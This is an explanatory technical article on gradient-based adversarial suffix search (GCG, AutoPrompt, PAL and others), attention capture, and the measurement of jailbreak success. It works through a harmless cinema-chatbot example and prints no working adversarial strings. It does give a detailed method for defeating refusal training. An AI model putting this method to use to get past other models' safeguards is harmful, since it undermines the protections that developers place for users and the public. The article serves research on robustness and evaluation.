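# Gradient-based prompt search and how adversarial tokens capture a language model's attention

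## Tokens, attention and refusal in a chat model

Gradient-based prompt search is a family of automatic methods for finding short strings of text that change how a large language model replies. A language model is a program that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next piece, or token. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer people and to decline certain requests. The strings mostly look like gibberish, but adding a successful one to the end of a request that the model would otherwise decline gets an answer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which finds such strings one token at a time. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025)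 later examined the internals of models under this attack and proposed that the strings work by taking over attention, the mechanism through which earlier text influences the processing of later text.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has its own embedding, a vector of d numbers. The model receives a prompt of T tokens as a table of T such vectors, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out.

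The search methods depend on a second way of writing a token, the one-hot vector, which has a one in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a vocabulary has only five entries, "tell", "me", "the", "ending" and "!". The one-hot vector for "ending" is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying it by the embedding table (five rows, d columns) picks out the fourth row, which is the embedding of "ending". Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same. Although embeddings can vary smoothly, tokens are discrete, and nothing in the vocabulary lies halfway between "the" and "ending". Zou and colleagues attribute the poor record of earlier automatic attacks on language models to this discreteness.

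### One attention head, step by step

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token position and update all of these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what one head computes.

Call the vector at the current position $x_i$. The head multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, two more learned matrices give a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$, and a value, $v_j = x_j W_V$. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) likens the key to an index entry and the value to the information itself. The head then compares its query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides by the square root of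 $d_h$, the length of the query. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and for a given position they add up to 1. The last step is a weighted sum of the values, which an output matrix $W_O$ brings back to the length of $x_i$:

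$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j W_O$$

(Both formulas leave out normalization and the encoding of word order.)

An example with invented numbers shows the property that matters most for adversarial strings. Suppose $d_h = 4$, so the divisor is 2, and the current position can attend to only three tokens: one from a user's request, one from an adversarial suffix, and itself.

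| Token | Query · key | Score | Weight | Weight if the suffix token's dot product were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request token | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| Suffix token | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | 0.936 |
| Current token | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.017 |

In the last column, the request token's key and its dot product with the query are unchanged, but its weight has dropped to about a fifth because the suffix token's score has risen and the weights must add up to 1. A token with a high enough score can therefore take most of the weight in that head without changing the other tokens. A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, which the head multiplies by the weight, so a long value vector with a small weight can contribute more than a short one with a large weight.

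### The residual stream

The outputs of the heads do not replace the vector at a position. The model adds them to it, then adds the output of a feedforward network, a block that processes each position separately. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving normalization aside again, layer $\ell$ performs

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h + \text{FFN}$$

where the embedding is the starting point, $x_i^0$. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation for the next one.

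Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, researchers can split a vector in the stream into the contributions of individual heads, then split each head's contribution by the earlier token it came from. Ben-Tov and colleagues use this decomposition for their dominance score, which measures how much a group of tokens contributes to an attention layer's output at one position.

The other comes from the restriction $j \le i$ in the sums. A position can read only itself and earlier positions, and it reads them at the same depth. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head in the third layer has access only to what the earlier tokens' streams hold by then. Appending a suffix to a request therefore leaves the request's vectors unchanged in every layer. The suffix can change only what later positions take from the request. Adversarial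 tokens placed before the request can change its vectors, since the request's own tokens can read them.

### A chat prompt from beginning to end

A chat model receives the user's message placed between pieces of text that the developer or the operator of the service supplies. From here on, the example is an invented cinema chatbot whose developers have trained it to refuse to reveal how films end. Asking for an ending is harmless, and so is the reply that the training suppresses.

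| Part, in order | In the cinema example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to help visitors choose a film | The operator |
| Request | "Tell me how the film ends" | The user |
| Adversarial suffix | A short run of unreadable tokens | The attacker, here the user |
| Template tokens | Fixed markers that close the user's message and open the reply | The chat software |
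| Reply | A polite refusal, or the ending | The model |

Chat templates differ between models. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, puts the instruction between an opening and a closing marker. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) compared templates with and without a safety prompt in front, and found that fine-tuned models were generally safer under chat templates than under plain-text ones.

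The template tokens carry no message of their own, but they matter because the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last template token. That vector must contain the information from the system prompt, the request and the suffix that determines whether the reply begins with "Sure" or "I'm sorry". Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, so the suffix can affect the first token only through attention, either directly or by way of other template tokens.

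### How a model comes to refuse

A language model trained only to continue text from the web has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then post-train it, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* lists three common techniques for this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of good replies, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a scoring model to people's preferences between replies and trains the chat model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate scoring model. In the cinema example, the preferred reply to a question about the ending would refuse and offer to describe the cast.

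A refusal is a sequence of tokens that training has made probable after certain prompts. The model computes it the same way as any other reply, without a separate gate. Later work finds a direction in the residual stream whose strength correlates with refusal. The training worked well, though not perfectly, when Zou and colleagues put 388 harmful requests directly to commercial models of 2023: GPT-4 complied with 8.0%, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and the two Claude models and PaLM-2 with none.

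Safety training also seems to act mainly on the start of the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite earlier work to this effect, and note that if an attacker writes the first words of the reply for the model, starting with an affirmation such as "Sure", the model often goes on to give the rest of the answer. The GCG search exploits this tendency by looking for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely, after which the model is left to write the rest.

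### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A user attempts a jailbreak by trying to get a reply that the model was trained to withhold. The cinema visitor does this by appending a suffix to the question about the ending, and the attack overrides the developer's wishes.

The victim of prompt injection is the user. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a page of film reviews, and whoever wrote the page has hidden in it an instruction to recommend one particular film. If the model follows that instruction, a third party has replaced the user's task. The model may have been willing to do the new task for anyone who asked, so the attack does not necessarily have to overcome a refusal.

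*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces jailbreaks and prompt injections together, as attacks that exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions to get past its safeguards. Automatic search can find adversarial tokens for either. The difference matters in practice for a study of attention, because the tokens compete with different text in each attack. In a jailbreak they compete with the user's request and the system prompt, while in an injection they sit inside material that the model was only supposed to read and compete with the user's instruction.

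### Counting successes

Studies report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, which is the share of attempted requests for which the attack obtained the unwanted reply. If a suffix makes the cinema chatbot reveal the endings of 30 films out of 100, its attack success rate is 30%. A suffix's universality is the share of requests on which it works, including requests not used in the search. To calculate either figure, a person or program must decide whether each reply counts as a success.

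The simplest judge is a list of stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", that counts a reply as a success if it contains none of them. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy for compliance. For example, if a user tries to get a model to reveal a film's ending, the reply "Endings mean different things to different people" passes because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't reveal the ending. "I'm sorry to spoil it, but the butler did it" fails because it contains "I'm sorry", even though it answers the request. Alternatively, a second language model can read the request and the reply and judge the content.

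Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks with both a list of stock refusal phrases and GPT-4o, using AdvBench, the set of harmful requests compiled by Zou and colleagues. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the success rate was 93.3% with the phrase list and 62.6% with GPT-4o. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. GPT-4o's rate was therefore about 30 percentage points lower on both models. The phrase list was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model that writes out its reasoning, because the reasoning text rarely contained a stock refusal. The success rate on that model was 4.0% when judged by GPT-4o.

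Matching against a phrase list does not always give the higher attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that scored zero on every model under string matching, while a stricter reading of the content gave rates as high as 43%. In another case it reports, changing the judge reversed the order of two models: a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. The order is steadier over larger groups of models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a model judge across 79 models. The keyword judge was again more permissive, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, which still allows neighbouring models to change places.

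Model judges can also be wrong. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 prompt-response pairs. The highest agreement was 92.3%, for a method that splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges did little better than chance against human labels. On replies that GCG had drawn from a Llama model, one judge scored 0.64 at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance.

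The two results are less far apart than they look. The second study sent a reply to human labellers only if another automated judge had already flagged it as harmful, which removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It therefore measures judges on the hard cases, and those are the ones that inflate a success rate. Mu's 400 pairs include refusals. (His other dataset leaves them out, and the best judge still reached 95.2% there, but those replies come from a single model and none of them from GCG.)

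Ben-Tov and colleagues, whose experiments supply much of the evidence on attention, use a classifier to grade each reply from 0 to 1. They count scores of 0.65 and above as successes, 0.35 and below as failures, and anything between as borderline. The borderline band keeps doubtful replies out of both groups, which helps when comparing what happens inside the model in each group. Success rates on this scale should not be compared with rates based on a phrase list, but changes in the rate within a single study that uses the same judge throughout are more reliable.

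### What an attention account has to show

The claim of attention capture is that adversarial tokens supply an unusually large share of what later positions take in, that the request and the system prompt lose influence as a result, and that the model answers because of this. Showing that a suffix works through attention is not enough to support this claim, because the suffix, like any other text in the prompt, can affect the reply only through attention. A suffix might instead take an ordinary share and succeed through what its value vectors contain, for instance by adding something that makes "Sure" more likely or weakens the tendency to refuse. High attention weights would not separate these possibilities, since a successful suffix could attract attention as a by-product. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure how much each group of tokens contributes, compare successful suffixes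 with harmless and failed ones, and change the flow of attention to see whether the cinema chatbot still gives away the ending.

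## How gradients find adversarial tokens

The GCG search optimizes suffixes only to make an affirmative opening more probable, so if they also capture attention, that is a by-product. The search needs a copy of the model's weights to trace how each part of the input affects the result, so researchers run it on open models.

### The objective

Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the whole prompt, from the system prompt to the last template token, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the opening that the attacker wants. This opening is the target. For the cinema chatbot it could be "Sure, here is how the film ends:". The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Zou and colleagues take the negative logarithm of that product as the loss, the quantity that the search tries to make small:

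$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(y_{1:H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(y_h \mid x_{1:n}, y_{1:h-1})$$

Only the suffix tokens in the prompt may change. A loss of 0 would mean that the model is certain to open with the target. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, and every reduction of 0.69 doubles the probability. The program can compute the loss without generating a reply. It puts the target after the template tokens, runs the model once over the whole text (a forward pass) and reads off the model's probability for each target token.

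The attacker ultimately wants the full answer, and Zou and colleagues considered using it as the target, but they give two reasons against doing so. A film's ending can be described in many ways, so a target that fixes one wording would penalize a suffix that gets the ending in other words. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. An affirmative opening avoids both problems, and the model usually continues with the rest of the answer.

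The target could be even shorter, since earlier work on models that accept images had found that forcing the first token was often enough. With text alone, Zou and colleagues saw a risk that a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. For example, a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would make the cinema chatbot say "Sure" and then tell a joke. Repeating the request inside the target rules this out.

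Even so, the target opening is only a stand-in for the answer, and a model can write it without answering. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes replies in which the model writes the opening and then refuses, and others in which it continues with something harmless that only looks like an answer. Across search methods, though, the loss is a good guide to success. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) ranked 14 methods on four open models by the loss they reached and by a model judge's scores for the replies, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

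The same work suggests that the stock opening makes the search less effective. On Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced it with an opening written by a copy of the model with its tendency to refuse removed. The median universality of the suffixes rose by a factor of more than 1.5. The model may rarely write a stock phrase in any circumstances, so part of the search's effort goes into producing that phrasing rather than overcoming the refusal.

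### One step of the search

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ suffixes of ten tokens, which is too many to try. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes one token at a time. A ten-token suffix still has about a million single-token changes, and finding the exact loss of each would take a million forward passes. GCG instead uses the gradient, which takes far less compute, to guess which changes are worth testing.

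A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input number changes. The program computes it with a backward pass, a second sweep through the network from the loss back to the input. Looking up a token's row in the embedding table has no gradient, but *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplying the table by a one-hot vector picks out the same row and does have one. The program can therefore calculate how the loss would respond if the vector's entry for any other token in the vocabulary rose slightly above zero.

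Xu and colleagues write out what this gradient amounts to. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token now at position $i$, and $e_v$ the embedding of some other token $v$. The entry for $v$ in the one-hot gradient is

$$g_{v,i} = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot e_v$$

which is the dot product of the loss gradient at the current embedding with the embedding of the new token. One backward pass thus yields a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. The scores have a simple meaning, because near $e_i$ the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the embedding:

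$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot (e_v - e_i)$$

The last term is the predicted change in the loss if $v$ replaces the current token. It differs from $g_{v,i}$ only by $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot e_i$, which is the same for every candidate at that position, so both give the same ranking.

A full step then runs as follows.

1. The program computes the one-hot gradient at every position in the suffix.
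2. For each position it makes a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.
3. It builds a batch of candidate suffixes. For each candidate it picks a position at random and then a token at random from that position's shortlist, so every candidate differs from the current suffix in one token.
4. It runs the model on each candidate and computes the exact loss.
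5. The candidate with the lowest exact loss becomes the current suffix, and the next step begins with a fresh gradient.

The gradient is used only to shortlist tokens. Every token on a shortlist is equally likely to enter the batch, whatever its rank, and the decision in step 5 depends only on exact losses. Step 4 takes nearly all the computing time.

In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues print it, step 5 compares the candidates with each other, not with the suffix they came from. If every candidate in the batch is worse than the current suffix, the best of them still replaces it and the loss goes up. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore score each run by the lowest loss it reached rather than its final loss.

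### A worked example

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the search is at one position in the cinema suffix. The current token's embedding is (0, 0), the loss is 2.0, and the gradient there is (−1, 0.5). The vocabulary contains four possible replacements. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Probability of the opening |
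|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| B | (2, −2) | −3 | −1.0 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| D | (−1, 0) | +1 | 3.0 | not tested | not tested |

Because the current embedding is (0, 0), the predicted change is the dot product of the gradient with the candidate's embedding. For B it is (−1)(2) + (0.5)(−2) = −3. With a shortlist of three, the program keeps B, A and C and drops D. In this example, the random draw puts all three into the batch.

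The exact losses reverse the predicted order. B, which was predicted to be by far the best, raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.6, and the probability that the chatbot starts giving the ending away falls from 0.14 to 0.07. A lowers the loss to 1.4 and C lowers it to 1.5, so the program keeps A. A method that relied on the gradient alone would have chosen B and made the suffix worse.

B's predicted loss of −1.0 was impossible because it would require a probability above 1. The straight-line estimate doesn't account for this limit, since it uses only the loss and its slope at one point.

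The example also shows how the error grows with distance. B lies in the same direction from the current token as C, but four times as far away. The estimate was off by 0.25 for C (1.25 against 1.5) and by 3.6 for B (−1.0 against 2.6). The part of the loss that a straight line misses grows at first as the square of the distance, so a step four times as long should have an error about sixteen times as large. Here it is about fourteen times as large. Ordinary training follows the gradient in very small steps, so the error hardly matters, but a token search must jump from one embedding to another, however far apart they are.

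Exact testing can reject bad tokens on the shortlist, but it can't recover good tokens that the shortlist left out. D might have had an exact loss of 1.0, but the program would never have computed it.

### One suffix for many requests

The search described so far optimizes a suffix for one request. To find a suffix that works on many, Zou and colleagues give each request its own target opening and loss, but use the same suffix for all of them. Each step is nearly the same as before, except that the program sums the gradients from all the requests before making the shortlists and sums the exact losses before choosing the winning candidate. Before summing the gradients, it scales down any that are longer than one unit so that a single request with a steep loss doesn't determine the shortlists.

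Suppose we add a second request to the cinema example, "Who turns out to be the murderer?", and the exact losses on it are 2.4 with candidate A, 2.5 with B and 1.7 with C. Added to the losses on the first request, the totals are 3.8 for A, 5.1 for B and 3.2 for C. The program now keeps C, although A was better for the first request. A shared suffix does slightly worse on individual requests than suffixes chosen for each one, but it works tolerably on all of them.

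The search begins with one request and adds another only when the current suffix succeeds on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all the requests at once.

They tested the method with 25 training requests and 100 others that the search never used. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting suffix succeeded on 88% of the training requests and 84% of the others. On Vicuna-7B, another open model of the time, it succeeded on 100% and 98%. These small drops are the original evidence for universality, because they show that the suffix's effect inside the model cannot depend much on the wording of a particular request.

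On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded more often than suffixes tailored to single requests. When Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests, only 56% succeeded, some 30 points below the shared suffix. The comparison is rough because the sets of requests differ, but the gap is large. The staged start may be part of the reason, since a hard request joins the shared search when the suffix already works on others, while a separate search for the same request starts from scratch. Cardoso and colleagues, who used GCG for a different purpose, also found that success depended strongly on the starting text and that parallel searches often finished with drastically different losses.

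The program can also add up losses from different models. The one-hot gradient has one entry per vocabulary item, so if models share a tokenizer, their gradients have entries for the same tokens and can be summed. (Gradients with respect to embeddings could not, because each model has its own embedding table.) Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models, two Vicuna and two Guanaco, and then tried it on commercial models from 2023 whose weights they could not see. It succeeded on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4, 37.6% with Claude 1 and 1.8% with Claude 2. Success on other models rose through the first half of the search, then started to fall while the loss was still slowly decreasing, because the search had begun to fit peculiarities of the models it ran on.

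### From HotFlip to GCG

Ben-Tov and Sharif trace gradient-guided search over tokens back to HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers. If a classifier labels film reviews favourable or unfavourable, for example, the attack looks for a small change to a review that flips its label. HotFlip contributed the estimate described above, the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector. In the version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, each step makes the swap with the best estimate without checking the exact loss, so it would have chosen B.

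A year later Wallace and colleagues introduced universal adversarial triggers. They optimized one short string over many inputs at once, so that adding the same string to almost any review would change its label. Shared suffixes for chat models use the same idea.

Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt in 2020 to find prompts that bring out what a language model knows, not to attack the model. Its procedure is already close to GCG's, since it uses the gradient to shortlist tokens and then computes exact losses for them. But AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its batch over all positions in the suffix. Both methods take the same amount of compute per step. If the chosen position already holds a good token, AutoPrompt tests its whole batch where there is little to gain, while most of the candidates in a GCG batch change other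 positions.

Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect. In 2023 they compared the methods on two tasks. In the harder one, the search had to find a prompt that made the model write a given string word for word. GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% and 3%. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, scored zero on both models. They let the input vary continuously and then convert the result back into real tokens, but a continuous input that works well may have no real tokens near it that also work well.

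The second task counted any reply that made a reasonable attempt at a harmful request as a success. When each request had its own search, GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was much smaller, at 99% against 95% on Vicuna and 56% against 45% on Llama 2. The lead was large again for shared suffixes on Llama 2, where GCG succeeded on 84% of unseen requests and AutoPrompt on 35%. The often quoted 88% against 25% measures how often each method reproduced exact strings on one 2023 model, and it overstates GCG's lead in getting single requests answered.

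All of these methods solve the same problem, and Ben-Tov and Sharif built *TROPT* as a common framework for them. In their notation the program looks for a trigger $t$, a string that minimizes a total loss over $N$ inputs:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the fixed text before and after the trigger, $y_i$ is the target, and $\oplus$ joins strings. A researcher can change the model, the loss, the search method or the inputs without changing the others. For example, moving fixed text from $p_i$ to $s_i$ turns the trigger from a suffix into a prefix. The loss can also measure something other than the response's opening. *TROPT* includes losses that reward attention to chosen tokens, the approach of *AttnGCG* (2024).

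The search can also be used to study models, with a different loss. Cardoso and colleagues search for the text that most strongly activates a given direction in a model's internal representation, then read that text to find out what the direction stands for. Their search doesn't involve refusal, but it faces the same obstacles of discrete tokens and searches that get stuck.

### GCG on newer models

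Later models have been harder for GCG to attack, though the evidence is patchy. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on three open models in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, using requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. On Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, it succeeded on 5.0% of the HarmBench requests and none of the JailbreakBench requests. Tan and colleagues also measured a low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B.

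However, age alone does not explain the pattern. In the same experiments, GCG reached 49.4% on HarmBench with Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model, but only 17.2% with Llama-2-7B, which is a year older. Xu and colleagues report a much higher 54% for GCG on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using requests from AdvBench, but different requests, judges and budgets can easily produce a gap of that size. The fall to 5% on Qwen3 is more informative than comparisons between separate studies because those experiments used the same procedure for all three models.

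Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking is the best evidence on how search methods compare on newer models. They gave 14 methods the same amount of computation, roughly what an original GCG run uses, on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. Each method ran 45 times per model (15 requests, three random starts each), and they ranked the methods within every run by the lowest loss reached. On average, PAL (about 3) and MAC (about 3.5) ranked better than GCG (about 4.5). Under their statistical test, two average ranks must differ by at least 1.48 for the difference to count as real, so PAL's lead over GCG counts but MAC's does not.

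MAC and PAL, the only methods that beat GCG, are both modifications of that 2023 method. MAC carries part of the gradient over from earlier steps, so that one misleading gradient has less effect, and PAL slightly changes how candidates are drawn. HotFlip did worst by a wide margin, and methods that relax the tokens into continuous vectors also did poorly, as they had in 2023.

These results are ranks, so a method can rank high on a model even if its attacks on that model rarely succeed. The results also come from fairly small open models, the largest with 26 billion parameters.

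### How much the gradient contributes

The toy example showed that the gradient can mislead because the straight-line estimate becomes inaccurate over a long jump. Xu and colleagues make a related criticism of the ranking itself. The predicted change is a dot product, so it grows with the length of the step as well as with how closely the step follows the direction of falling loss. A distant token at a poor angle can therefore outrank a nearby one at a good angle.

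The remedy ranks candidate tokens by direction first, using the cosine of the angle between the step to each token and the negative gradient. The cosine is 1 when the two are perfectly aligned, regardless of the step's length. The program keeps the best-aligned tokens, samples from them with a preference for larger predicted gains, and computes the actual loss for each sampled token.

In the toy example, the cosine is 0.89 for A and 0.95 for both B and C. B and C lie in the same direction, so the dot product ranks B far above C only because B is four times as far away. Xu and colleagues object to this mixing of direction and distance, but their remedy would still have preferred B, because it ties B and C on direction and then favors the larger predicted gain. With only two places on the shortlist, it would also have dropped A, the best of the three. Separating direction from length filters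 out distant tokens at poor angles, but the program still needs the exact test to catch a distant token at a good angle.

Xu and colleagues report that the new ranking raised success rates and reduced the number of steps. Their full method succeeded on every request they tried with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and a Mistral model, but it also uses a different loss, so these results do not isolate the effect of the ranking. I-GCG, an earlier variant that still ranks by dot product, also reached 100% on all three models in the same comparison, so a search can evidently succeed despite mixing direction with length, though the mixing may waste steps.

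In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) compared drawing candidates at random with drawing them from the gradient's shortlist, on models trained to resist prompt injection. With the same number of exact tests, both methods led to about the same average loss over 50 examples.

Ciosek and colleagues ran experiments that seem at first to suggest the opposite. They replaced the true gradient with a prediction, which avoids the backward pass. A linear formula, fitted beforehand on data from earlier GCG runs, estimates the gradient from the model's internal vectors during an ordinary forward pass. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, including the exact test. As a check, they also tried suffixes of random tokens. The table gives the attack success rates on the two models where GCG worked reasonably often.

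| Model | Requests | Random suffix | GCG with true gradient | GCG with predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Both versions of GCG beat random suffixes by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence of the gradient's effect, because the random suffixes went straight to the model without any search. Ciosek and colleagues note that their baseline tests whether any odd string works and is not a version of GCG with random candidates. The gap between 5.9% and 49.4% combines the effects of the shortlist and the repeated exact tests. It does not conflict with the finding on injection-resistant models, where the random candidates did go through exact tests.

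The table's other comparison, between true and predicted gradients, has two possible explanations. The predicted gradient may preserve most of what is useful in the true one, or the search may work even with inaccurate gradients because the exact test rejects the bad candidates.

A second set of experiments in the same work gives some support to the latter. Ciosek and colleagues attacked the embeddings directly, moving the vectors along the gradient without converting them back into tokens or using an exact test to choose among alternatives. The predicted gradient usually did worse than the true one in this setting. On Qwen2.5-3B with HarmBench requests, success fell from 24.5% to 11.6% for a one-step attack and from 72.1% to 18.7% for a ten-step attack. Results on JailbreakBench were more erratic, and the predicted gradient did better in one variant. This evidence is only suggestive, because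 the two settings differ in more than the exact test and each had its own predictor.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark tests this more directly. One of its 14 methods, RAL, is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, so it picks candidates at random but still tests each one exactly. HotFlip uses the gradient but doesn't test any candidates. Together, the two methods make it possible to examine the gradient and exact testing separately.

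| Method | Source of the candidates | Exact test | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | Yes | about 3 |
| GCG | Gradient | Yes | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | Yes | about 5 |
| HotFlip | Gradient | No | last |

The results for RAL and GCG are too close to distinguish, so a search with no gradient did about as well as the best-known gradient method for the same amount of computation. One reason is that RAL never runs a backward pass and can use the saved computation for more steps. The toy example suggests another reason. If the program had drawn A, C and D at random and tested them, it would also have found A. As long as a fair share of random swaps lower the loss, testing a few and keeping the best will make progress.

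PAL, however, ranks about two places above RAL, which is more than the margin of 1.48. Since RAL is PAL without the gradient, this is the best evidence in the benchmark that gradients help, although the comparison is imperfect because RAL also tests fewer candidates per step. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the benchmark on embedding models, gradient methods again did well, with PAL, MAC and GCG taking the first three places in that order. Embedding models turn a passage into a single vector for search engines, and the task was to add a string that pushes a passage up the results.

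Small differences in this field call for caution. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared two implementations of GCG with identical settings on the same 45 tasks. The average losses were nearly equal (0.597 and 0.633), and one implementation did better on 25 of the 45 tasks, about what chance would produce. Because luck affects a single run this much, a study needs many runs to show that a gradient helps a little.

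Most of GCG's power therefore seems to come from repeatedly testing candidates exactly and keeping the best. HotFlip shows that the gradient achieves little without this step. Using the gradient to filter candidates before the exact test appears to save computation, by an amount that depends on the model, the target and how the program samples from the shortlist.

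## How attention to a group of tokens is measured

The statement "the model attends to the suffix" can mean several things. A chat model computes separate attention weights for every head, layer and position, so anyone who makes the statement has to choose which weights to use and how to combine them. The weights also leave out the value vectors. If the cinema chatbot gives away an ending after reading a suffix, the suffix could have received most of the weight in some layer and still added almost nothing to that layer's output.

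### The attention score

The simplest kind of measure is an average of attention weights. *AttnGCG*, which adds a reward for attention to the suffix to the GCG loss, defines its attention score this way. Let $O$ be the positions of the tokens in the target opening, such as "Sure, here is how the film ends:", and let $a_{i,j}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$. The score of a single token is its average weight over those positions:

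$$s_j = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} a_{i,j}$$

The score of a group $G$, such as the suffix or the request, is the average over its tokens:

$$s_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} s_j$$

The weights come from the model's last layer. The formula uses one weight for each pair of positions, but each head in the layer produces its own weight for that pair, so a program must combine them, for instance by averaging. One forward pass provides all the weights, so the score takes little compute. The score also has a gradient, so a search can optimize it directly.

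### Choices that change the answer

Comparing two groups of tokens by their mean attention weight can give the opposite result from comparing them by their sum. Suppose a request has 5 tokens with a weight of 0.02 each, and a suffix has 20 tokens with a weight of 0.01 each. The suffix has the lower mean but the higher sum, 0.20 against 0.10. Attention capture concerns the total attention a group receives, so the sum fits it better. The choice matters less when following one suffix through a search, because the suffix's length stays fixed and the mean and the sum rise and fall together.

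Any added text also tends to lower the request's share of attention, because the weights must add up to 1. In *AttnGCG*, the request's average score is 0.077 when the model receives it alone and 0.058 when it is followed by the search's starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks. The score therefore falls by about a quarter before the search changes any tokens. A fair comparison for an adversarial suffix is the same request with an ordinary suffix of the same length.

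The result also depends on the token position at which attention is measured. The last template token is not in $O$, so the *AttnGCG* score leaves out the step that produces the first token of the reply. And because the target opening is already in the context, the score for a failed suffix describes how the model processes words it would not have written. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead take their main measurements at the last template token.

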